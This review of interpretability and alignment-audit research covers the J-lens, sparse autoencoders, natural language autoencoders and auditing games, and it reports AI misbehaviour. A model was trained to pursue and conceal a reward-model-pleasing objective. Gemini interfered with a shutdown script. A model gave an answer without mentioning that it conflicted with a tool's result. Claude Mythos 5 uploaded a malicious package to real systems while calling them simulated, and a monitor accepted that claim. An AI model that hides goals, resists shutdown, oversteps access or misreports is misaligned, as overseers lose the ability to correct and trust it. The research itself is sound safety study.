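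Suppose the right answer gets 3 points for being correct and loses 4 for seeming harmful, while the wrong answer gets 0 and loses 0.5. Their total scores are −1 and −0.5, so the head attends to the wrong answer. Without the refusal query, the scores are 3 and 0, and the head attends to the right answer.

Goel and colleagues tested the natural guess that the refusal feature acts against the feature for correct answers. They compared the refusal feature's interactions with those of 1,000 random pairs of features. It hardly interacted with the correct-answer feature, but its interaction with the harm feature was 3.4 standard deviations below average.

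They then steered against the refusal feature, which brought accuracy back to 93 percent. Changing only the queries of some attention heads in the middle layers worked equally well. This narrower intervention supports the claim that the feature works through attention, whereas suppressing the feature everywhere might restore the answers in some other way, such as by making the whole response less cautious.

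A second prediction was that the model would avoid the wrong answer if that answer seemed more harmful than the right one. Increasing the harm feature on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81 percent. On the simplest version of the explanation, reducing the harm feature on the right answer should also have helped, but it did not do so reliably. The team suggests that several features spread over many layers may represent harm, so suppressing one isn't enough.

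The intervention served as both a test and a form of control. The test provides good evidence because the result could easily have been different and a narrower version of the intervention gave the same result. The intervention is weaker as a form of control because Goel and colleagues did not compare steering with a baseline, such as a prompt that asks for the correct answer whatever the user's purpose, or measure how steering affects other requests. An operator may also prefer the model to withhold an answer from someone who says they want to cause harm.

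Without looking inside the model, researchers could still have found the drop in accuracy and seen that the base model answers every question correctly even under harm pressure. But they would have had trouble choosing between the three explanations, since all three predict wrong answers. The team presents the work as preliminary, and it covers one model and one type of question.

### The Jacobian lens

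Attribution graphs require a transcoder with millions of features. In July 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which uses only the model's own weights and gradients. For any activation, it lists words that the activation tends to make the model output, either immediately or later in the text.

A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in one list changes when someone slightly changes each number in another. Here it relates an activation *h* at layer ℓ to the activations after the last layer, at the same token and every later one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study that introduced the lens, averages this table over a thousand prompts and uses the result, *J*, as a shortcut past the remaining layers:

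*J* = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at layer ℓ)

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

The model already uses the matrix *W* to turn its final activations into a score for each token, norm is its usual rescaling step, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, applies *W* to the activation without *J*, but it works badly in early layers.

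Averaging across prompts removes effects that depend on one context. If a small push in some direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.4 on one prompt and 0.2 on another, the average is 0.3. If it instead raises the score by 0.3 on one prompt and lowers it by 0.3 on the other, the average is zero.

In the study's main experiment, models answered questions that require an unspoken intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to work out that the animal is a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured the activation along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and swapped the two values, changing nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

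Across 50 such questions, the exchange produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the intermediate words took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model represents the spider first and uses it to find the number. This helps answer the objection that the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer, "8".

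The study makes the broader claim that the lens reveals something like a global workspace. In neuroscience, this is a proposed store that holds the few things a person is aware of at any moment and makes them available to many brain processes. To test whether lens directions have a special role in the model, the researchers found the intermediate concept by another method and split its representation into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 percent, and in 6 percent when the researchers stopped the swap from affecting the lens directions.

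Other tasks barely depend on these directions. Researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped its "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Researchers using a black-box method would have seen only two correct answers, with no hint that the model uses its representation of the language in one task and not the other.

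### Corrections and doubts about the lens

Anthropic asked an outside researcher to assess the study. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but takes no strong position on the comparison with the brain. The reviewer considered whether a model might combine a general idea of "Frenchness" with "capital city" to get "Paris", without first working out that the country is France. The difference in timing makes this unlikely in Claude. But when the reviewer replicated the work on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the country and swapping the answer worked about equally well on some prompts, as the rival explanation would predict.

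*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-Lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Too little data is probably not the reason. Increasing the number of text sequences from 30 to 150 made little difference, and the reviewer notes that 10 prompts were almost as good as a thousand in Anthropic's own comparison. GPT-2 is a very small model by current standards, and it may do less of the multi-step reasoning that the lens reveals.

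In the first third of the layers, the J-lens's word lists are mostly noise, which could mean that these layers contain nothing to read or that the lens reads them badly. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* supports the second explanation. Errors build up as the gradient passes back through the network, so the R-lens, a corrected version of the J-lens, treats certain steps, such as rescaling, as constant when calculating the gradient. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens but only at layer 14 with the J-lens. Ablating the R-lens directions also reduced accuracy more than ablating the J-lens directions on nearly all the models tested. The readings did not improve on the smallest models.

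This weakens the claim that the workspace begins about a third of the way through the model, though one piece of evidence for that boundary was obtained without the lens. The original researchers gave Claude a blend of two countries' names and found that early activations were a similar blend, while activations from about a third of the way onwards mostly matched one country or the other.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens again. Their J++ lens sorts activations into groups, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and gives little or no weight to groups that produce poor readings. It also includes the R-lens correction and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens.

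Even so, the reviewer expects false positives and considers the J-lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. In the comments on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, one reader responded with a test of whether the lens could detect when Qwen2.5-7B had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple method based on word counts scored 0.690, a smaller lead than the reader had required in advance.

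### Known and unknown concepts

If internal methods are best for suggesting hypotheses, that could also explain the mixed record of SAEs. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the best-known failures, in probing and steering, all involve concepts that researchers chose beforehand.

SAEs have done better when researchers are trying to find out which concepts are involved, such as which themes predict whether people click on a headline, or which concepts a model represents while it adds two numbers. A concept like "surprise" is familiar, but the researcher may not have known that it predicts clicks. An SAE can suggest it without anyone labelling examples first.

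This distinction fits the evidence well, though Peng and colleagues also cite some recent successes in using SAEs for known concepts. Discovery needs a baseline as much as detection does. A language model can also read a thousand headlines and suggest themes, so an SAE is worth using only if it finds better ones or costs less. Researchers also need new data to rule out features that match by chance.

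Lindsey and colleagues make a similar case for attribution graphs. They think simpler tools such as probes can often test a hypothesis once someone has it, but thinking of the right hypothesis will become harder as models grow more capable. When the method works, a trained user can often see the main mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and the overall picture within two hours. They say their findings surprised them, but they didn't record their expectations in advance, so it is hard to know how much the graphs improved on informed guesses.

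### A case that needed no internal methods

Researchers can sometimes get the right hypothesis from the model's own text. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models working through a series of maths problems interfered with a script that was about to shut down their computer. This looked like possible self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind investigated the same behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

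The researchers began by reading Gemini's written reasoning, which mostly concerned finishing the maths problems and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. This suggested that the model was unsure which instruction took priority. Gemini stopped resisting when they changed the prompt to state clearly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than completing the task, and they did not need a probe, an SAE or a circuit for either step.

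Written reasoning can be false, as the model's account of addition was, but changing the prompt was a separate test whose result did not depend on the reasoning being accurate. If Gemini had been trying to preserve itself, stating the priorities more clearly should have made less difference. The result shows that confusion about the instructions was enough to explain this case, though it doesn't rule out self-preservation in other situations, or in a model that complies because it recognises a test. A researcher who had started with the model's internals could have spent weeks looking for a survival drive that the behaviour gave no reason to assume.

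## Does access to internals help auditors explain a model's behaviour?

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden goals or unwanted behaviour, usually before its developer releases it. Audits involve both hypothesis testing and control, because auditors test explanations of the model's behaviour and the developer uses the results to decide whether to release or correct it. Access to internals has helped auditors trace some strange behaviour to its source, and evidence from internals suggests that one Claude model's perfect score on a safety test depended partly on recognising the test. But tools that use only prompts did better in the broadest comparison, and internal evidence added little when Anthropic investigated real incidents.

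### A game with a hidden objective

Auditors of a real model never learn whether they found everything. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which the organisers knew what there was to find. One team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover that objective without knowing anything about the training.

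The objective was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training in imitation of human judgement. The organisers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Haiku about these errors through documents and then trained it to exploit 47 of them, and it began to exploit the other five as well. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly score them highly, so this is good evidence that Haiku had learned the general aim. The organisers also trained it never to admit to this aim.

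The four teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers gave each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. Three teams answered correctly, and all three made their breakthrough by finding the few training documents about reward-model errors. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed. Because only one team lacked the data, nobody can tell whether it failed for that reason or because its members were less skilled.

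A single researcher on one team used SAEs to find those documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the SAE features that became active, and found one that was most active on the incriminating documents. Anthropic then found that searching the training data for text with a similar meaning worked equally well without using the model, because the sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving badly.

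The SAE had a clearer advantage when the researchers started from the odd behaviour. Searching the data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe only finds more recipes. But while the model wrote the recipe, features for reward-model errors were active alongside those for cooking, and switching the error features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. Searching could find suspicious documents but couldn't link them to the model's behaviour, as this intervention did.

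The teams also got useful hints from behaviour alone. When they wrote the start of the model's answer to look like private notes, the rest of the answer sometimes showed that the model was avoiding mention of reward models. Anthropic concluded that the study didn't establish whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice.

### Was Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaving well because it recognised the tests?

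A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model's 2025 safety report, describes an attempt to measure this effect. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in 100 invented scenarios designed to prompt unethical behaviour, such as deleting evidence. But in more than 80 percent of them it also wrote that the situation looked like a test.

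The researchers first compared SAE features in the finished model with those in an earlier version. Four features had become more active on tests of misalignment, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content". They added six related features and four difference vectors, such as the activation for "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation for the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". They then reran the tests, subtracting one of the 14 vectors at every token.

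| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned, normal | Misaligned, vector subtracted | Misaligned, older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios (100) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The often-repeated figure of about 8 percent comes from the most effective vectors on the first test. Most of the others gave between 0 and 5 percent, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it believed the scenarios were real. The original zero is also imprecise, because a model that misbehaved in 3 percent of such scenarios would still show no misbehaviour in 100 of them about one time in 20.

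As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features, which reduced talk of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions. This makes it unlikely that subtracting just any vector of similar length would have had the same effect. The random features had the same length as the ten chosen SAE features but not as the four difference vectors, so they are a weaker control for those.

Steering might also have changed something other than the model's recognition of a test. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the deletion, which is unusual when these models misbehave without steering. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have made it reason less well. The vectors could also have contained some of the model's sense of right and wrong. Anthropic considers this less likely because the vectors' source texts don't mention ethics, but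 two of the SAE features were labelled "rationalism and AI safety" and "lessons or tests from fate or God", which might have moral content. And subtracting the feature for "fake or suspicious content" might make a model less suspicious of a harmful request, whether or not it is in a test. In longer audits, subtracting that feature mostly made Sonnet 4.5 go along with bad instructions, which could have happened because it was less able to recognise a test or because it was less suspicious of harmful requests in general.

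The researchers also checked whether the features mattered without steering. They collected 1,000 answers from the earlier version of the model and looked at those that didn't mention a test. The four features predicted slightly better than chance which of these answers were misaligned, so they may play a small part in ordinary behaviour.

A method that needs only output scores found the same growth in awareness. It exaggerates whatever changed between two models:

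amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If Sonnet 4 gives a token a score of 1 and Sonnet 4.5 gives it 2, then α = 1 produces a score of 3. The amplified model generated text identifying the scenario as a test more often and earlier. This shows that the newer model has a stronger tendency to do this than the older one, but not how it would act if it stopped recognizing tests. More realistic scenarios could show that without access to activations, if the model doesn't recognize them as tests.

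Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model was still at least as well aligned as earlier ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, agrees that awareness of being tested isn't the main reason for the better scores, since the model also improved in situations it couldn't have distinguished from real use. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

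### Turning an activation into text

The Sonnet 4.5 experiment required researchers to guess which features to subtract. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes an activation in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from three copies of the model they wanted to study:

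1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers save one activation, *h*, usually from about two thirds of the way through the layers.
2. The verbaliser receives a prompt that asks for a description, with *h* in place of one token's starting vector, and writes a description, *z*.
3. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer *h* came from, reads only *z* and produces a new activation, *ĥ*.

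Training minimises the reconstruction error, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The reconstructor learns from this error by gradient descent, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a lower error. If "a poem about an animal" leads to an error of 0.5 and "a rhyme that will end in rabbit" leads to 0.3, training makes the verbaliser more likely to produce descriptions like the second.

At first, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The team therefore began by training it on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might be using to predict the next word. During reinforcement learning, a penalty for moving too far from this starting point keeps the text readable.

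The team scores an NLA by the share of the variation in activations that it reproduces. For example, if an activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the average activation is (0, 0), guessing the average gives a squared error of 1. A reconstruction of (0.6, 0.3) has a squared error of 0.25, so the score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning.

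### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

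The researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked. This result strongly supports interpretability as a way to test hypotheses, because the guess could easily have been wrong, and as a way to control models, because it identified training data that the developer could repair. A search for mismatched languages might have found the same data, but somebody would have had to think of running it.

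In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested the model had worked out 491 in advance, and an attribution graph confirmed that it attended more strongly to its own answer than to the tool's. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think the model registered the discrepancy at that point and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

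The team also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that the model didn't express. They took 50 random tokens from each answer and counted the answer as aware if the NLA's description of any of them referred to a test. On ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of answers counted as aware, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 26 percent of answers counted as aware on a well-known coding benchmark, 16 percent on a test of destructive actions and under 1 percent in conversations with real users.

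Because one description in 50 is enough for an answer to count as aware, these percentages depend heavily on how many tokens the team reads. If the descriptions were independent and six in 1,000 indicated awareness, 26 percent of answers would count as aware. The measure also missed awareness in a blackmail scenario, where the model mentioned a test more often than the NLA detected awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the figures only to compare conditions. The measure rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away, and it was the same or lower after they rewrote prompts to be more realistic. They didn't compare it with asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test, though a model might not answer honestly.

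### Can a description go beyond the activation?

The verbaliser is a full language model, so it can add details that the activation doesn't contain. For example, an activation might encode only "Korean history", and the verbaliser might name a particular king because kings often appear in such texts. A linear probe or an SAE has much less capacity to do this. Training also rewards the verbaliser for any text that helps the reconstructor, and doesn't directly reward truth.

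The verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code, in which the words no longer mean what they seem to. But reconstruction got only slightly worse when the team paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points or translated them into French, so there was little sign of a code.

A bigger problem was that the descriptions often made false claims about the text the model was reading, and more training didn't reduce how often this happened. Claims were more likely to be true if they were about broad themes rather than details, or if they recurred at several tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. These checks cover only claims about the text, which a reader can compare with the original. Auditors mostly want to know about the model's reasoning, and nobody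 can check claims about that in the same way.

Interventions partly answer this question. The team edited a description, passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the two outputs as a steering vector. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a planned rhyme, the poem changed to match about half the time. The vector might have this effect simply because it promotes the word "mouse".

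A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without naming any number, made odd answers more common than a random vector did. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using, although the model's preference for even numbers was fragile and didn't appear in the public version.

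### Replaying the auditing game with NLAs

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) points out that human auditors can't replay a game once they know the answer, so later studies used AI agents as auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had such an agent audit the Haiku model that pleases reward models, without access to its training data. The agent found the hidden objective in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3 percent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found a description of this as a known bias of reward models.

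SAEs didn't reliably help. The team had trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text that didn't include the invented documents. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them. When the agent could search just the data that contained the documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added no benefit.

The NLA's success may not come entirely from reading activations, because its verbaliser began as a copy of the Haiku model with the hidden objective. That model had already learned about the invented errors, so the verbaliser might have described them from memory. The team thinks the training drew out knowledge the model already had. One result suggests that the activations mattered too. NLAs trained on a later layer started from the same copy but didn't mention reward models, and earlier work with SAEs had also found the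 concept of reward models only in the middle of the network. Starting the verbaliser from an ordinary copy of Haiku would be a stronger test, since that copy wouldn't already know about the errors.

Someone who wants to know what the model was computing when it wrote the recipe needs to know whether the information came from the activation or the verbaliser's memory. The source may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the objective.

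An activation oracle is a related tool that answers a researcher's question about an activation, such as whether the model is aware of being tested. Researchers train it on examples where they know the right answer. The question format makes it easier to ask about a particular property, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10 percent in either direction, and that oracles produced confident but made-up explanations. They consider an NLA's mention of a concept stronger evidence because no question prompted it.

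NLAs require far more computation than probes. Each description of an activation is about 500 tokens long, so describing every activation at one layer of a 10,000-token conversation would mean generating five million tokens. This makes NLAs better suited to investigating a few suspicious answers than to continuous monitoring.

### Do white-box tools beat prompting?

Testing tools on a single model with a single secret can't show which ones work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They taught the behaviour with either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained the models not to confess, using a standard method and a stronger one that explicitly penalised confessions.

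An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. One correct guess counted as a success, which makes the scores rather generous. With only an ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools were all black-box. They used another language model to write many varied prompts and returned all the answers to the agent:

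| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the tool has begun | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The benefit of white-box tools depended on how the researchers trained the model. With standard training against confession, five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained on documents, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. With the stronger training, the tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. Honesty steering lowered the averages because it made models confess to faults they didn't have and led the agent to follow false leads. Activation oracles and another kind of steering were the most useful white-box tools, while SAEs helped little overall.

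The Haiku model in the auditing game had also learned about reward models from documents. If models trained on documents are easier to audit in general, the NLA's success may not extend to models that learn bad behaviour in other ways. The prompting tools have the same weakness. By having the model continue plain text, auditors found the behaviour in 86.6 percent of runs on the easiest models, but on models trained with conversations and the stronger method, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

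SAEs did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an SAE, whose features for regulation prompted it to ask the right questions. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no white-box tool helped the agent discover that.

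The agent often had the evidence but didn't know how to use it. When a model cheated on programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code, the SAE showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about code. A more capable agent, or a person, might have done better.

The comparison also put white-box tools at some disadvantage. The SAE and the oracle read activations from 50 general prompts rather than from moments when the model was behaving oddly, which is when an SAE had been most informative in the original auditing game. The best prompting tools let the agent suggest what to look for. But Sheshadri and colleagues had already put considerable work into filtering the white-box output, which was too long and noisy for the agent to use in raw form.

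Prompting may be weaker against a model deliberately hiding an ability. The UK's AI Security Institute ran an auditing game in which one team trained models to underperform on tests and another tried ten ways of detecting them. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access wasn't enough to identify those models, though that alone doesn't show that white-box access was sufficient.

### Investigating real incidents

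In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and used login details from one of the 15 systems that installed it. The model kept writing that the internet it was using was a simulation.

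The investigators wanted to know whether the model really treated its surroundings as simulated, and their clearest evidence came from prompts. When they showed Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, it judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, its reasoning had clearly treated the systems as real for only about 1 percent of its actions. The investigators also reran the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to the upload. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead with the upload about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

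The internal evidence pointed in the same direction but was much weaker. In 44 of the 234 actions (19 percent) where the reasoning called the environment simulated, NLA descriptions suggested that it was real. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often an NLA would suggest this in a genuine simulation. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. It found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in similar sentences.

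In some NLA descriptions, the model was also "building a justification for continuing" when it answered questions about its actions. Anthropic points out that this may just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. For another model in the incidents, the investigators found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which it had said it wouldn't attack real targets but carried on anyway. But they found no reliable signs in answers where it chose to stop.

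Anthropic calls the internal evidence for Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own and says that it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But the company had relied on written reasoning in July, when it reported that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise, and it later said that it shouldn't have drawn such a strong conclusion from the model's own words. When Anthropic tested one of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor accepted the claim in the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated, and so missed the incident.

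## Should interpretability be judged by its uses or by its explanations?

Internal methods have had mixed results in auditing, steering and editing models, and researchers draw different lessons from this. Some want to judge each method by whether it helps with a practical problem. Others think a full explanation of how networks compute is worth pursuing even if it takes many years to become useful, and a few doubt that anyone will ever produce one. The first two groups largely agree about evidence, since both count a successful prediction as progress, but they disagree about how soon research should become useful and how closely the first dangerous AI systems will resemble today's.

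### Early demands for usefulness

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper complained in a series of posts that engineers hardly ever used interpretability tools on real problems. In one post, he used a parable about two researchers trying to fix a racially biased classifier to argue that a method should get no extra credit for being difficult or interesting.

Casper wanted researchers to test their tools on tasks an engineer would care about. A tool might lead to new predictions about how a model handles unusual inputs, guide edits that change what the model does, or let someone replace the model with a simpler program that does the same job. A researcher who cared only about explanation could also accept the prediction test, and replacing a model with a program is among the strictest proposed tests of understanding.

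Casper also pointed out that most published explanations concerned tasks a person could solve with a short program. The hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis, and on such tasks researchers already know roughly what to look for. This criticism is fair to the work on modular addition and on choosing between "Mary" and "John", but it fits less well with the later finding that Claude chooses rhymes in advance, because the researchers had expected something else.

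Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) went further, arguing that whatever people hope to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. Segerie observed that researchers tended to explain a behavior only after they had discovered it. For example, they measured language models' performance during training and noticed that the models suddenly learn to continue repeated patterns. Looking inside the models only showed that induction heads appeared at the same time.

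Segerie was especially doubtful about searching a model for dangerous features. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises dangerous objects. A deceptive model might also have no thoughts about deception. Segerie quotes a comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for a jungle but would still do something if it were put in one.

Later evidence supports part of this. Prompting tools did best in AuditBench, and reading Gemini's reasoning was enough to explain why it resisted shutdown. But Anthropic's misuse monitor is a clear exception, because a probe made it about eight times cheaper. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that Segerie has valid reasons for doubt, but points out that a critique this broad has to hold in the vast majority of plausible cases. One exception doesn't refute a claim qualified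 by "probably", but it does mean that people have to check each use separately.

### Google DeepMind's argument for proxy tasks

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up its ambition to reverse-engineer networks completely. Its argument has three main premises:

1. The goal is to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which may arrive soon and will probably resemble today's language models at first.
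2. Researchers easily persuade themselves that they are making progress, so they need tests that could show otherwise.
3. Partial understanding has already been useful, while complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach.

The team concludes that researchers should choose a goal that matters for safety, which it calls a North Star, and then find a proxy task that stands in for the goal and can be measured on current models. If the North Star is to discover whether a future model is secretly pursuing its own aims, the proxy task might be to find an objective that another team has hidden in a current model. Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's reasoning, steering and probing, and develop more complicated ones only if these fail.

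The team's experience is good evidence that researchers need such tests. It spent much of 2024 trying to improve SAEs, largely by lowering their reconstruction error without making their descriptions longer. Nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful, so the team couldn't tell whether the improvements mattered. It learned much more by testing SAEs as probes, where they did worse than raw activations.

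The evidence that partial understanding is enough is weaker. The team's leading example is the experiment that steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against recognising tests. It showed that a simple method can reveal a problem, but it gave a poor estimate of the problem's size.

The argument also depends on how likely the ambitious approach is to succeed. Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, in July 2025, says Nanda's view of the field moved from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". Suppose complete understanding would be worth 100 points and has a 2 percent chance of success, while a set of partial methods would be worth 5 points and has a 60 percent chance. The expected values are 2 and 3, which favours the partial methods. A 4 percent chance of complete understanding would raise its expected value to 4 and reverse the result, but nobody can estimate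 such chances to within two percentage points.

### Predictions as proxy tasks

For the Google DeepMind team, a proxy task can be an engineering problem or a prediction that a particular intervention will have a particular effect, provided the prediction follows from a hypothesis and could turn out to be wrong. The team would judge a new method against simpler ones, but it would judge an explanation mainly by whether it leads to nontrivial predictions.

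Goel and colleagues' study of harm pressure meets this standard, because suppressing the refusal feature restored the right answers, as they had predicted.

The team adds that the explanation should concern something relevant to safety, and many researchers disagree. It holds work on toy networks and very small language models to a higher standard, because these models may have quirks that larger ones don't. The explanation of modular addition made excellent predictions, but the team would still want to know how it helps prepare for AGI.

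Any proxy task can become misleading once people start optimising for it, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". Suppose it catches 95 percent of those lies and 5 percent of all others. It would then catch 86 percent of the lies in a test where nine tenths are explicit, but only 14 percent in real use if one tenth are.

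The team sees the same danger in its work on whether models recognise names. Many different vectors could stop a model from saying "I don't know" just by disrupting it, so finding one would prove little. The team found its result interesting because the search that found the vector did not involve refusals.

Its general advice is to keep looking for flaws in one's own proxy tasks and replace any that stop tracking the real goal. This is sensible, but it doesn't include a way to recognise when a task has stopped tracking a goal that researchers can't measure. Testing a finished method on several tasks that weren't used to develop it would catch some failures, but not those hidden by a weakness that all the tasks share. For example, none of the tasks might include lies that the model never spells out.

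### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, has defended what Gao calls ambitious mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand networks fully. Gao was giving a personal view, not OpenAI's. The argument also has three main premises:

1. Researchers often can't distinguish between hypotheses about a model by observing its behaviour, but they could if they knew the mechanism.
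2. AGI will probably be very different from current models, and people who know why a method works can better predict when it will fail.
3. Researchers can measure progress towards full understanding, so they don't have to rely on faith.

Gao compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives only a little information, and the programmer may form a misleading picture. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing and can expose several wrong assumptions at once. The research on invented facts supports this, because researchers needed an intervention to show that refusal was Claude's default.

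One argument for judging interpretability by its explanations is that they stay useful longer, since someone who makes a method work by trial and error doesn't know when it will stop working. For example, the failure of Google's averaging probe on long prompts was predictable from the arithmetic. But that arithmetic explains a monitoring method. An explanation of one model's circuit may not last as well, because the circuit for choosing names already differs somewhat between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium.

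Gao also warned that many practical methods would eventually break, and later events support this. In December 2025, Google DeepMind called reading a model's written reasoning "remarkably convenient and powerful". Within a year, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned that it was becoming less reliable. However, researchers detected the decline by measuring behaviour and then turned to monitoring activations, and neither method requires complete understanding.

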